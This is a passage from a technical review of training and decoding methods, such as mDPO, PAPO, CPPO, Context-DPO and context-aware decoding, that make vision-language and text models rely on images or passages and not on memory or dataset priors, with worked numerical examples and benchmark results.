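In the third category, a striking part of the image distracted the model from the part the question was about. For example, the bright orange of a parrot drew it away from the correct region. The fourth category contained questions about a small area of the picture, such as what was on a television screen. Both models got these wrong, but in different ways. When asked about the sport in one such picture, the ordinary model defaulted to the common answer "tennis", while the model trained with the adversary relied on a cat in the picture.

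All four kinds of error are consistent with a model that still uses the image but interprets the question less accurately. But these are selected examples, so they do not show how much of the 16-point loss each kind explains.

Results from methods that leave the encoding alone support the same diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues' direct penalty slightly improved UpDn's accuracy on open-ended questions. *RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) kept a question-only classifier but used it to change how much the main model learned from each example. An example counted for less if the question alone made the correct answer easy to guess, and for more if it pointed to a wrong answer. For a question about the colour of a banana, this reduced the loss from 0.22 to 0.06 when the banana was yellow and raised it from 0.69 to 1.20 when it was green.

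On VQA-CP v2, their model's accuracy rose from 42.85% to 68.65% on yes/no questions and hardly changed on open-ended ones (43.20% to 43.18%). The base model differed from Grand and Belinkov's, so the comparison is not exact, but the result shows that a large gain on yes/no questions need not come with a large loss on open-ended ones.

### Unstable gradients and a gradual start

The reversed gradient also makes training unstable. The encoder receives one gradient that makes its encoding more useful and another that makes it less informative. Early in training, the adversary has learned very little, so the second gradient is mostly noise. Grand and Belinkov found that the adversary made the size of the encoder's gradients fluctuate considerably. When they gave the adversary's loss a weight above 1, many runs failed to converge because the gradients grew without limit. At a weight of 0.001,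 none of the models they tried on v1 beat the ordinary model.

Ganin and Lempitsky had already met this problem and raised λ smoothly from 0 to 1 during training. They set λ = 2/(1 + e^(−10p)) − 1, where p is the fraction of training completed, so λ was 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 halfway through. Grand and Belinkov added an initial delay. In their best schedule for v2, the encoder received no reversed gradient for the first 2,000 steps. The gradient's strength then rose linearly over the next 4,000 steps and stayed constant for the rest of training, which lasted at most 16,000 steps in total.

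On v2, no combination of weights tested without the schedule beat the ordinary model on the test set. Adding the schedule raised accuracy from 36.33%, which was below the ordinary model, to 42.33%, which was 3.5 points above it. Nearly all of the improvement came from open-ended questions, where accuracy rose from 30.41% to 40.76%. Accuracy on yes/no questions rose only from 59.33% to 59.74%. The schedule may have helped because it gave the encoder time to learn the types of question before the adversary began to remove information about them.

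The schedule did not solve the larger problem, because held-out accuracy on v2 and accuracy on the original VQA v2 data were both still about 11 points below the ordinary model's.

On v1, every scheduled run scored lower than the run with the same weights and a constant adversary, and many runs diverged. Grand and Belinkov suspect that the delay gave the model time to learn the stronger priors in v1. Their ordinary model began to overfit after roughly 2,000 steps on v1, about twice as fast as on v2. If the delay is long enough for the encoder to learn what questions mean, the model may also have time to learn to guess answers from those priors.

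### Why the two studies disagree

On the original VQA datasets, Ramakrishnan and colleagues reported losses of 0.1 to 3.7 points with both terms, while Grand and Belinkov found losses of 11 to 16 points with the adversary and offered three possible explanations.

One possible explanation is a trade-off, in which their models did better on the VQA-CP test sets but may have lost accuracy on familiar data as a result, though this does not fit the size of the gains well. On v1, Ramakrishnan and colleagues' SAN gained 16.6 points on VQA-CP and lost 3.7 on the original data, while Grand and Belinkov's model gained 7.8 and lost 16.3. SAN started from a much lower score, so it had more room to improve, but a simple trade-off would not produce both results.

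Another difference is the entropy term, which Grand and Belinkov did not use. It helped UpDn in the 2018 experiments, where the model lost 2.95 points on VQA v2 with the adversary alone and 0.73 with both terms. But even without the entropy term, UpDn lost far less than Grand and Belinkov's model, which lost 14.5 points on the same dataset without a schedule.

That leaves differences in implementation, which seem the most likely cause of most of the gap. Both groups used a version of UpDn on v2 and gave the adversary's loss a weight of 0.005, but the same weight can have quite different effects depending on the batch size, the learning rate and how the code averages the loss. Grand and Belinkov could not check these details because, to their knowledge, the 2018 code was not public. Their results show that the method can seriously reduce accuracy on familiar data, but they don't show that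 it always does.

### Whether the bias leaves the encoding

Belinkov and colleagues applied the same method to natural language inference, giving the adversary only the encoding of the second sentence. Test accuracy on SNLI fell by less than a point, to 83.56%. In their study of transfer, the adversary improved accuracy on 9 of 12 other datasets, mostly by less than two points, although one gain was 6.5. Accuracy on SNLI fell by 1.1 points on average, far less than with the swapping method.

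Although the adversary scored poorly at the end of training, the encoding still revealed the label, because the bias remained in a form that the adversary had failed to use. Belinkov and colleagues found this by freezing the encoder and training a new classifier on its encodings of the second sentence. The new classifier did almost as well as one trained from the start to use only the second sentence.

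Part of the reason may be that training never changed the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. Even an encoder with random weights preserved enough information for a new classifier to reach 63.26% accuracy, compared with 34.28% for always choosing the most common label. A classifier can still detect a word such as "nobody" in the encoding unless training specifically removes that information.

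Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, had found the same effect in classifiers for tweets, using an adversary to remove signs of the writer's race from the encodings. By the end of training, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time, no better than chance, but a new classifier of the same design reached 56.0% on the same data. An adversary's failure may therefore mean only that the encoder changed faster than the adversary could adapt.

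In 2018, Ramakrishnan and colleagues reported that a question-only classifier scored 24.84% with SAN's ordinary encodings and 13.85% after training with both terms. They concluded that they had restricted the information in the encoding. But the lower score came from the adversary that had trained alongside the encoder. A new classifier might have scored higher, which weakens the result.

Using several adversaries at once removes more of the bias. Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*, trained up to twenty against one encoder, then froze the encoder and trained twenty new classifiers on its encodings. With encodings of 2,048 numbers, the size that Belinkov and colleagues had used, the best new classifier scored 66% after training with no adversary, 62% with one and 53% with twenty. The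 bias was easier to remove from smaller encodings. With 256 numbers, a single adversary lowered the score from 65% to 44%. On other datasets, the models trained with twenty adversaries scored an average of 2.5 points higher than the ordinary model, compared with 1.6 points for one adversary.

But those adversaries and new classifiers were linear, so they could only add up weighted numbers from the encoding. When Stacey and colleagues trained a more flexible classifier on encodings from a model with ten linear adversaries, it scored 66%, as if there had been no adversary. More flexible adversaries lowered that only to 62%. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) note that their theoretical guarantee for gradient reversal requires the adversary to be able to represent every function that the main classifier can. With a weaker adversary, the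 main classifier may still use information that the adversary missed.

In one comparison, penalising the model's own output removed more of the bias from the encoding. When Belinkov and colleagues swapped the first sentence and penalised correct labels, a new classifier scored below the random encoder's 63.26%, but only at settings that also hurt accuracy on SNLI. At a moderate setting, the method weakened the link between each of the ten most revealing words and a prediction of "contradiction" by 43% to 88%. At a stronger setting, it strengthened the link for seven of the ten.

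## Comparing the same answer with and without context

A relative penalty trains the model to give the correct answer a higher probability with the context than without it, but sets no target for either probability. The margin loss in *ParamMute* was one example, since it fell to zero once the context raised the answer's probability enough. Most other relative penalties are for vision-language models, which answer questions about images in free text. Many of these penalties build on preference optimization, which trains a model to rate one response above another.

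### Preference training without the images

The most common form, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts with two copies of a model. Training changes one copy, while the other, the reference model, stays frozen. The "reward" of an answer y to an input x measures how much more likely training has made that answer:

r(x, y) = β · log [P(y | x) / P_ref(y | x)]

The constant β is often 0.1. In standard DPO, each training example has a better and a worse answer to the same input, and the loss is −log σ(r_better − r_worse). The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The difference starts at zero, so the loss starts at log 2, or about 0.693, and it falls towards zero as the difference grows.

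When the input includes an image, a model can lower this loss without using the image if the wording of the two answers is enough to show which is better. In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small vision-language model, on 10,000 preference examples, once with the images and once without. The version trained without images did as well or slightly better on MMHalBench, which tests for hallucination, here meaning descriptions of things that are not in the image.

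Reinforcement learning can have the same problem. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, trained models without images and then tested them with images. A 3-billion-parameter model still improved about half as much as it would with image training, and a 7-billion-parameter model improved nearly four fifths as much.

### The conditional loss

The mDPO method adds a second comparison, in which the answer stays the same and the image changes. If m is the original image, m′ a degraded version, q the question and y the better answer, the conditional loss is

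−log σ(r(m, q, y) − r(m′, q, y))

Writing out the two rewards shows that the difference inside σ is β times the increase in context gain since training began, with the degraded image in place of a missing one. The loss falls whenever this gain rises, which can happen in two ways. The table applies the loss to the World Cup example, with β = 0.1. The last column adds mDPO's anchor, a further loss explained below.

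| Change in the model | P("three") with passage | P("three") without | Context gain | Conditional loss | With anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.15 | 1.39 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| Better use of the passage | 0.99 | 0.15 | 1.89 | 0.668 | 1.337 |
| Weaker memory | 0.60 | 0.091 | 1.89 | 0.668 | 1.362 |
| Much weaker memory | 0.60 | 0.015 | 3.69 | 0.585 | 1.278 |
| Both probabilities fall | 0.30 | 0.015 | 3.00 | 0.616 | 1.344 |

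The model can reach a conditional loss of 0.668 by raising the answer's probability with the passage to 0.99 or by lowering its context-free probability to 0.091, although only the second change penalises context-free answers. The probability with the passage soon reaches its limit because it cannot exceed 1, but the context-free probability can keep falling indefinitely. If it falls far enough, a model that halves its probability with the passage still gets a lower loss than one whose probability with the passage is close to 1.

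The gradient is also larger for the second change in this example. The loss gives the two log-probabilities equal and opposite weights, but the size of the gradient on each logit is proportional to 1 − P, as with the log P penalty. At the start, the downward push on the context-free logit is therefore about twice the upward push on the with-context logit (0.85 against 0.40).

The push weakens as the gap widens, but with β = 0.1 it halves only after the context gain has risen by about 11. For a one-token answer, this means the ratio of the two probabilities has grown by a factor of about 59,000. The conditional loss therefore includes something close to a plain log P penalty for short factual answers. But in a 100-token description, a rise of 0.11 per token is enough to halve the push.

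### The anchor and the degraded image

DPO often lowers the probability of both answers, but lowers it more for the worse one, an effect known as likelihood displacement. To prevent this, mDPO adds the loss −log σ(r(m, q, y) − δ), called an anchor, with δ normally set to zero. This loss rises if the better answer becomes less likely with the original image than it was before training. In the table, the anchor gives better use of the passage a slightly lower total loss than letting both probabilities fall. But the much weaker memory still has the lowest total, because the anchor doesn't penalise a drop in the context-free probability.

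Wang and colleagues' mDPO adds the conditional loss and the anchor to standard DPO. On Object HalBench, Bunny described at least one absent object in 43.0% of its responses before training, 44.3% after DPO and 27.0% after mDPO. Removing the conditional loss from mDPO raised the rate to 40.3%, and removing only the anchor raised it to 34.3%. The largest gain on MMHalBench was on questions with a false premise about the image, where the average score was 1.50 out of 6 after DPO and 4.17 after mDPO.

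Some of the reduction in hallucination may come from mentioning fewer objects. On another benchmark, AMBER, Bunny's descriptions after DPO covered 74.1% of the objects present, compared with 67.4% after mDPO. It is also unclear from the scores whether the model became more confident with the image or less confident without it.

The researchers also tested a direct penalty by adding an anchor that pushes the reward of the better answer below zero when the image is degraded. With everything else unchanged, the anchor raised the hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 29.3% to 34.7% and lowered the MMHalBench score from 2.98 to 2.85. Explicitly penalising the answer without proper context therefore brought no benefit when added to a relative loss.

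The choice of degraded image also affected the results. The default is a random crop covering less than 20% of the original, which removes most of the evidence but still looks similar. Using an unrelated image instead raised the hallucination rate from 27.0% to 40.7%, about the same as the rate without the conditional loss. Wang and colleagues argue that unrelated images are too easy to identify. A long description of one photograph is usually so implausible for another that the model learns little from the comparison. Zhu and colleagues had used unrelated images successfully in 2020, but their system chose from a fixed list of short answers.

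### Keeping the correct answer preferred

The conditional loss compares one answer across two contexts, whereas *Context Blindness in DPO* (Ko, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares a pair of answers. One answer matches the image and the other includes a hallucination. The full context contains an image, a question and a caption, and the degraded context omits the caption but keeps the image.

Ko and colleagues measure context blindness with Contextual Preference Gain. They first calculate a preference score, which is the reward of the correct answer minus the reward of the hallucinated one. The gain is this score with the caption minus the score without it. Models with a higher gain hallucinated less. Models trained with DPO had gains close to zero, which the researchers interpret as blindness to context.

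That interpretation is somewhat too strong. DPO's rewards are relative to the reference model, so before DPO training a model has a gain of exactly zero, however well it uses captions. A gain near zero shows that DPO barely changed the model's use of the caption.

C²-DPO combines ordinary DPO on the full context with two more losses. The first is −log σ(Contextual Preference Gain), which rewards a stronger preference when the caption is present. The second applies DPO to the degraded context, so that the model still prefers the correct answer when the caption is missing.

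The second loss discourages the model from reducing the first by lowering its preference score without the caption. Suppose the score is 0.5 with the caption and 0.4 without it. Training can increase the gain from 0.1 to 1.0 by raising the score with the caption to 1.4 or by lowering the score without it to −0.5, which would make the model prefer the hallucination when it has no caption. The first loss falls to 0.313 in both cases, but the second stays at 0.513 if the score without the caption remains 0.4 and rises to 0.974 if that score drops to −0.5.

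The ablation supports this design. The figures are the percentages of responses on Object HalBench that contain a hallucination.

| Losses | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with full context | 5.9 | 2.5 |
| Plus DPO with degraded context | 7.1 | 3.3 |
| Plus the contrast | 5.9 | 3.5 |
| Plus both | 4.8 | 1.6 |

Both models improved when the contrast was combined with the loss that protects the degraded context, but without that loss the contrast did not help LLaVA and made Qwen worse. But the differences are small. Wang and colleagues tested mDPO on 300 examples from this benchmark, and in a set of that size the gap between 3.5% and 1.6% would be about six responses.

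C²-DPO is thus evidence for comparing contexts, but not for penalising correct answers given without context, since one of its losses does the opposite. In a small text-only experiment, Ko and colleagues treated the user's question as the context and compared it with an empty prompt. This raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's win rate on an instruction-following test from 24.1% to 25.9%, but the experiment did not involve supplied documents or answers from memory, so it is not evidence for the penalty either.

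### Penalising confidence without the image

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach in *Staying VIGILant* and try to reduce what they call "blind confidence". Their method, VIGIL, uses the same conditional loss as mDPO but removes access to the image differently. The model processes the full image as usual, but a mask prevents the text part of the network from reading any of the results.

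It makes sense for C²-DPO and VIGIL to treat the degraded side differently. The image still supports the correct answer after C²-DPO removes a caption, so the model should go on preferring that answer. VIGIL blocks the image itself, so any remaining confidence comes from the question, the model's memory or the earlier words of the answer.

The mask worked better than altering the image. On the hardest part of POPE, which asks whether particular objects are in a picture, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 86.9 with the mask, 85.9 with shuffled images, 85.6 with blurred ones and 84.7 with black ones. Xiao and colleagues suggest that black images do badly because they are unlike the model's usual inputs. Black images, like any blanked context, are also easy to recognise.

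Removing the comparison between the two states lowered the score on the part of POPE with randomly chosen objects from 88.5 to 85.3, which suggests that the comparison itself was useful. Like mDPO's scores, these come from questions with images, so they do not show how much of the change came from lower confidence when the images were absent.

VIGIL also multiplies the conditional loss by a gate, 1 − tanh|context gain|, which reduces the pressure on answers that already depend on the image. If an answer is four times as likely with the image as without it, the gate is 0.12, and at forty times it is about 0.001. But because the formula uses the absolute value, the gate is also 0.12 when the answer is four times as likely without the image, which is when a penalty would be most useful. The gate still helped a little, since removing it lowered the score by 1.1 points.

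### The reinforcement learning version

Preference optimization needs written answers to compare, while in reinforcement learning the model writes its own. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to each question and checks the final answers automatically. It then makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. A correct final answer earns the same reward whether or not the model read the image properly.

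Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, examined 200 wrong responses from a model trained with GRPO. They attributed 67% of them to errors in perception, such as assigning a length to the wrong side of a triangle. Their method, PAPO, adds a term to GRPO that rewards a large difference between the model's outputs with the full image and with a masked one. Randomly masking 60% to 80% of the image worked best.

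The difference is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Each response the model writes with the full image has a context gain, which is its log-probability given that image minus its log-probability given the masked image. The divergence is the average of these gains over all such responses, right or wrong. Like the conditional loss, it can grow if responses become more likely with the image or less likely without it.

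Wang and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, logic, counting and general knowledge problems with images. They grouped the tests by how much the answers depended on the image. The table shows average accuracy in percent for versions of Qwen2.5-VL. DAPO is a later variant of GRPO.

| Training | Less dependent on the image | More dependent on the image | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 3B | 51.89 | 42.97 | 47.92 |
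| GRPO with PAPO, 3B | 53.39 | 45.57 | 49.92 |
| GRPO, 7B | 62.51 | 54.11 | 58.78 |
| GRPO with PAPO, 7B | 63.50 | 59.37 | 61.66 |
| DAPO, 7B | 57.58 | 51.79 | 55.01 |
| DAPO with PAPO, 7B | 65.83 | 59.82 | 63.16 |

With GRPO, the gains were larger on problems that depend more on the image, as expected if the model had learned to read images better. These scores come from questions with their images, so they reflect better answers and not just a wider gap between the two conditions. A second manual check found 30.5% fewer perception errors.

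Two details weaken the result. Much of the 7B model's improvement over GRPO on image-dependent problems came from a counting test, where accuracy rose from 73.94% to 89.81%. On the other three tests in that group, the average gain was under two points. The largest improvement, over DAPO, is partly due to the ordinary 7B DAPO run collapsing late in training.

### Collapse at high weights

The weight on PAPO's divergence has a narrow useful range. For the 3B model, average accuracy rose from 48.55% at a weight of 0.005 to 49.26% at 0.01 and 49.92% at 0.02, then fell to 34.38% at 0.04. GRPO without the extra term reached 47.92%. The 7B model collapsed at 0.02 unless Wang and colleagues added further safeguards. Masking the entire image also made collapse happen sooner.

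A collapsed model inserted unrelated words into its reasoning. As the collapse began, more tokens reached GRPO's limit on how far a single update can change their probabilities. The entropy of the model's output also rose with both the full and masked images.

A model can increase the divergence without changing its answers when it has the image. Suppose it must answer yes or no, and says "yes" with a probability of 0.9 with the image and 0.1 without it. The divergence is 1.76. If the probability of "yes" without the image drops to one in a million, the divergence rises to 12.1, although the model's answers with the image are the same. The model can always gain more by making the response even less likely without the image.

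The accuracy reward cannot keep growing in this way, because it is 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO compares these rewards only within each group, so if all the responses in a group are right, or all are wrong, the accuracy term provides no gradient, but the divergence term still does. Because the same weights produce the outputs with and without the image, the divergence term can then easily damage the responses written with the image.

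Wang and colleagues compared four safeguards on a 7B model that would otherwise collapse. A stronger penalty for moving away from the reference model prevented the collapse, with an average score of 60.42%. A term that keeps the entropy low with the full image also prevented it, with an average of 61.12%. The same term applied only to the masked image delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. Applying the term to both images, which they call Double Entropy Loss, gave the highest average, 61.66%.

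Low entropy probably helps because it stops the model from widening the divergence by spreading its probability over many irrelevant tokens. It does not cap the divergence, however, since the model can still be certain of a different answer when the image is masked. Even Double Entropy Loss did not prevent the collapse at a weight of 0.04. The loss also encourages the model to be confident when most of the image is missing, which is awkward for a method meant to reduce guessing.

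### Bounded measures of the difference

One remedy is to replace the divergence with a measure that has a maximum, such as total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes, so it cannot exceed 1. In the yes-or-no example, it rises only from 0.8 to 0.9 when the probability of "yes" without the image drops to one in a million. By Pinsker's inequality, the KL divergence is at least twice the square of this distance, so increasing the distance raises the minimum value of the divergence without rewarding ever smaller probabilities.

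Lin, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *To Reason or to Fabricate*, use this inequality to train text-only models whose earlier training included the answers to some of their exercises. They want the model's reasoning to differ from what it writes when the prompt reveals the answer. Instead of the divergence, they use a judge model to compare responses written with and without the revealed answer, and convert its verdicts into a reward of 0 or 1. Average accuracy on mathematical and general reasoning was 55.5%, compared with 54.0% for standard reinforcement learning. This is evidence about a related method, because the comparison adds a hint to the prompt instead of removing context.

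Rezaei, Gholami and colleagues (2026), in *CPPO*, apply a bounded loss to images. They compare the original image with two altered versions. One has a harmless change, such as slightly different colours, and the other loses most of its content. With D_keep and D_remove as the KL divergences between the output for the original and the outputs for these two versions, the loss is

−log σ((D_remove − D_keep) / 0.1)

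The loss cannot fall below zero. If the harmless change has no effect on the output, the loss is 0.31 when D_remove is 0.1 and 0.007 when D_remove is 0.5, so widening the gap further can lower it very little. Including D_keep also discourages the model from reacting to every change in the image.

A heavy weight on this loss appears to reduce accuracy less than a heavy weight on PAPO's loss. In tests on a 3B model trained on geometry problems, the best weight was 0.02, with an average accuracy of 38.6%. Doubling it reduced accuracy to 35.2%, still slightly above the 34.7% for GRPO. With PAPO, the same doubling reduced accuracy by more than 15 points, although the training data and benchmarks were different.

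### Selecting the tokens that need the image

Rezaei and colleagues have two other objections to PAPO. Many tokens in a response, such as those stating that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, do not depend on the image and should not change when it is missing. And if the model has misread the image, increasing the divergence can reinforce the mistake.

CPPO therefore applies its loss only to the half of the tokens whose entropy rises most when the image loses its content, and only in responses with above-average rewards. In the geometry experiment, each restriction improved accuracy more than the bounded loss did alone. Applying the loss to every token raised accuracy from 34.7% to 35.0%, selecting tokens raised it to 36.6%, and selecting responses as well raised it to 38.6%.

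The main comparison used the same training data for all three methods. The 3B model averaged 37.8% with GRPO, 38.1% with PAPO and 40.0% with CPPO, and the 7B model averaged 46.7%, 46.8% and 48.2%. PAPO thus had almost no advantage over GRPO. These benchmarks did not include the counting test that had contributed heavily to PAPO's original gains.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens See Equally*, go further and stop maximising the divergence altogether. They measured it for each token and found that most tokens hardly depended on the image, while a small number depended on it heavily. Numbers and geometric terms had higher values than less informative words. Their method, Perception-Grounded Policy Optimization, uses these values to decide how much of the accuracy reward each token receives:

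1. It takes the logarithm of one plus each token's divergence, which reduces the influence of extreme values.
2. It rescales the results within the response so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.
3. It gives tokens scoring below 0.4 a weight between 0 and 1, and tokens scoring above it a weight of up to 3.
4. It rescales the weights so that they average 1 over the response.

For four tokens with scores of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1, the final weights are about 0, 0.44, 0.89 and 2.67. The total reward stays the same, so the model gains nothing by making its outputs with and without the image diverge more. The method has no context-free penalty, yet Ye and colleagues report better results than PAPO on seven benchmarks. One weakness is that step 2 always gives the highest-scoring token a score of 1, even in a response that barely uses the image. *PRPO* (2026) also gives more of the reward to tokens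 that depend on the image, but gives less weight to those whose probabilities are unstable under small changes to the pixels.

Ranking is another way to limit the effect of extreme values. *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures how much less likely a response becomes without the image and, separately, without the question. It converts both measurements to ranks and bases the reward on the lower rank. A response that describes a striking part of the picture but ignores the question, as in Grand and Belinkov's parrot example, therefore gets little reward.

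## Other ways to make a model rely on context

Some other methods of making a model rely on its context also deliberately reduce correct answers given without context, some may reduce them as a by-product, and others have no effect on them. Comparing these methods helps show whether a model must lose closed-book accuracy to follow its context. They all apply to text-only language models, where direct tests of the penalty are scarce.

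### Training on altered passages

One approach is to fine-tune a model on passages that contradict what it remembers. For example, a researcher can change Argentina's World Cup total in a passage to four and train the model to answer "four". Remembering the real total doesn't help here, so the model can't succeed by suppressing its memory only when the passage is missing, as it can under a context-free penalty.

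In *DisentQA*, Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the 11-billion-parameter language model T5 on questions that people had typed into Google. They altered passages by replacing the answer with another name of the same type, such as "Brazil" for "Ukraine" in a passage about the neighbours of Belarus and Romania. They also used empty and random passages, for which the target answer was "unanswerable".

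Training a model to answer "unanswerable" when it has no context penalises correct answers given without context, and also specifies what the model should answer instead. The experiment therefore comes close to testing the penalty directly, both with and without altered passages. All figures are percentages.

| Training passages | Correct with original passage | Correct with altered passage | "Unanswerable" with random passage |
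|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3 | 66.8 | – |
| Original, empty and random | 80.8 | 69.3 | 27.7 |
| Original and altered | 80.7 | 79.6 | – |
| All four | 78.3 | 85.0 | 99.3 |

Adding empty and random passages to the original ones raised accuracy on altered passages by only 2.5 points, while adding altered passages raised it by 12.8 points. Adding both worked best. "Unanswerable" targets therefore seem to be a poor substitute for altered passages, though useful alongside them.

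When trained without altered passages, the model replied "unanswerable" to every question with an empty passage but to only 27.7% of those with a random one, although its training data included 85,540 random passages. It had mostly learned to detect missing passages. Once the training data included altered passages, the model also recognised nearly all the random ones.

A model trained to reply "unanswerable" whenever the passage is empty loses all its closed-book accuracy in that format. Neeman and colleagues avoided this loss with a second version that gives one answer from the passage and another from memory. When a passage named the actor Freddie Highmore as the first person on the Moon, this version answered "Freddie Highmore" from the passage and "Neil Armstrong" from memory.

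With empty passages, the memory answer was correct 31.1% of the time, compared with 27.7% for a model trained only to answer without passages. Much of this accuracy came from answers that were also in the fine-tuning data. On questions whose answers were not in that data, the two models scored 7.4% and 9.8%, respectively. The model also did not always separate the two answers, which were identical for 18.5% of the altered passages.

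### Keeping the old closed-book answers

Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, also used altered passages but treated context-free questions in the opposite way. In their method, knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT), the target for an empty or irrelevant passage is whatever the model answered before fine-tuning. If M is the original model and M′ the fine-tuned one, the targets are

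M′(c, q) = the passage's answer, if c contains one

M′(c, q) = M(q), if c is empty or irrelevant

The context-free examples thus act as a retain set, preserving the model's answers even when they are wrong. For example, a model that remembers "two" as the number of World Cups is trained to answer "two" when it has no passage.

Li and colleagues did not use the correct answer here because training a model to give it when the passage doesn't contain it teaches the model to ignore passages. They found that such training made models more likely to ignore even relevant passages. How informative the training passages are can therefore affect a model's use of context even without a penalty.

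One of KAFT's altered passages described Roger Waters and David Gilmour as bandmates in the Rolling Stones. The KAFT model named the Rolling Stones as their group and labelled its answer as coming from the context, while a model fine-tuned without altered passages answered "Pink Floyd". KAFT teaches a model to follow its context while deliberately preserving the answers it gives without one.

### Preferring the passage's answer

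Context-DPO trains a model to prefer the answer in an altered passage to the one it remembers. With c′ as the altered passage and r as the DPO reward, the loss is

−log σ(r(c′, q, passage's answer) − r(c′, q, remembered answer))

Both rewards depend on the altered passage, and the loss does not include P(a | q). It lowers the probability of the remembered answer only when a passage contradicts it, so a model could in principle learn to prefer the passage and keep all its closed-book answers. But the same weights produce answers with and without a passage, and nothing in the loss protects the closed-book ones, so closed-book accuracy could drop as a by-product.

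In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark, ConFiQA, from facts about well-known people, places and other subjects. They altered passages so that, for example, the English footballer Bobby Moore became an American. On questions requiring a single fact, Context-DPO raised the share of answers that followed the passage from 35.8% to 69.7% for Llama3-8B and from 24.0% to 74.3% for Qwen2-7B.

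Ordinary fine-tuning on the same preferred answers reached only 36.9% and 24.8%. This suggests that penalising the remembered answer was essential, but Bi and colleagues' fine-tuning baseline seems to have been weak. In *ParamMute*, Huang and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning to train LLaMA3-8B on unaltered documents, and its agreement with the passages in the same part of ConFiQA rose from 26.2% to 78.0%. The scoring rules differ slightly, but probably not enough to explain the gap.

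The gains from Context-DPO also vary between models. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) tested it on newer models, counting only answers that matched the passage's answer exactly. On the single-fact questions, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 49.0% to 76.7%, while Qwen3-8B fell from 64.2% to 63.9%.

Bi and colleagues report no harm to performance on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. This is somewhat reassuring about general ability, but TruthfulQA doesn't test whether the model can still recall Bobby Moore's nationality after training on passages that change it.

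### Training a model to refuse

A model can also learn to refuse when its documents don't contain the answer. *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (Song, Sim and colleagues, 2024) trains models to do this with Trust-Align, which applies DPO to about 19,000 pairs of responses. When the documents contain the answer, the preferred response gives it with citations. When they don't, the preferred response is a refusal and the other attempts an answer.

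Trust-Align is designed to reduce unsupported answers. It differs from a context-free penalty because its rejected answers may be right or wrong. Song and colleagues took these answers from a fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B that had responded when it should have refused. The documents for unanswerable questions were similar to ones that contained the answer, so the model couldn't learn when to refuse just by checking whether documents were present.

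The refusal examples made a large difference on ASQA, a set of questions that need fairly long answers. The documents supported an answer to 64% of the questions. LLaMA-3-8B answered 56% of the questions after full training, but all of them when Song and colleagues left out the refusal examples. Its score for distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions was 65.5 out of 100 with those examples and 39.2 without them.

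The model also refused somewhat too often. On two other datasets, the documents supported answers to 29.5% and 20.7% of the questions, but the model answered only 22.4% and 15.5%. All the test questions came with documents, so these results do not show whether it would refuse a question asked without documents.

### Subtracting the context-free prediction

Context-aware decoding, the method that Shi and colleagues proposed with the World Cup example, changes no weights. At each step, the model predicts the next token twice, once with the context and once without. The method then combines the two logits for each candidate token y:

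new logit = (1 + α) · logit(y | c, q) − α · logit(y | q)

The new logits are converted to probabilities, and the model chooses its next token from the resulting distribution. This is equivalent to multiplying each with-context probability by e^(α × context gain) and rescaling so that the total is 1. It shifts probability towards tokens that the context has made more likely and away from the others.

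Suppose a model still slightly prefers "two" after reading the World Cup passage. In the table, "four" stands for all other answers.

| Answer | Without passage | With passage (α = 0) | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 80% | 50% | 30.5% | 15.5% |
| Three | 10% | 40% | 61.8% | 79.5% |
| Four | 10% | 10% | 7.7% | 5.0% |

With α = 1, the unscaled value for "three" is 0.40² / 0.10 = 1.6. For "two" it is 0.50² / 0.80 = 0.31, and for "four" it is 0.10² / 0.10 = 0.10. Dividing each by their sum, 2.01, gives the last column.

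Setting α to 0 restores ordinary decoding. If there is no context, the two predictions are identical and the formula returns the original logits whatever the value of α, so closed-book answers don't change. The method requires computing a second prediction for every token.

The method helped older models. Shi and colleagues tested LLaMA-30B on questions whose passages contained a substituted answer, and the method raised its accuracy from 9.6% to 37.7%. With the original passages, it raised accuracy from 23.8% to 34.0%.

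Like a context-free penalty, the subtraction can count against a correct answer that the model already knows. Suppose the model gives "three" a probability of 0.99 without the passage and 0.90 with it, while "four" has 0.01 and 0.10. With α = 1, the subtraction raises the probability of "four" to 0.55, although the model preferred "three" both with and without the passage. FLAN-T5, which had trained on the same question dataset, did slightly worse with the method when the passages were unaltered. The 11-billion-parameter version fell from 85.5% to 82.5%.

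The method has also done poorly on some newer models. In *Beyond Black-Box Interventions*, it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on ConFiQA's single-fact questions from 49.0% to 38.1%, and Qwen3-8B's from 64.2% to 62.0%. The passages contradict well-known facts, so agreement between memory and passage cannot explain these drops. They may occur because the subtraction can promote any token that is very unlikely without the context, even if the passage gives it little support. A variant called COIECD, which uses entropy to limit the adjustment, scored 60.1% with Llama and 73.6% with Qwen.

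### Muting the layers that carry recall

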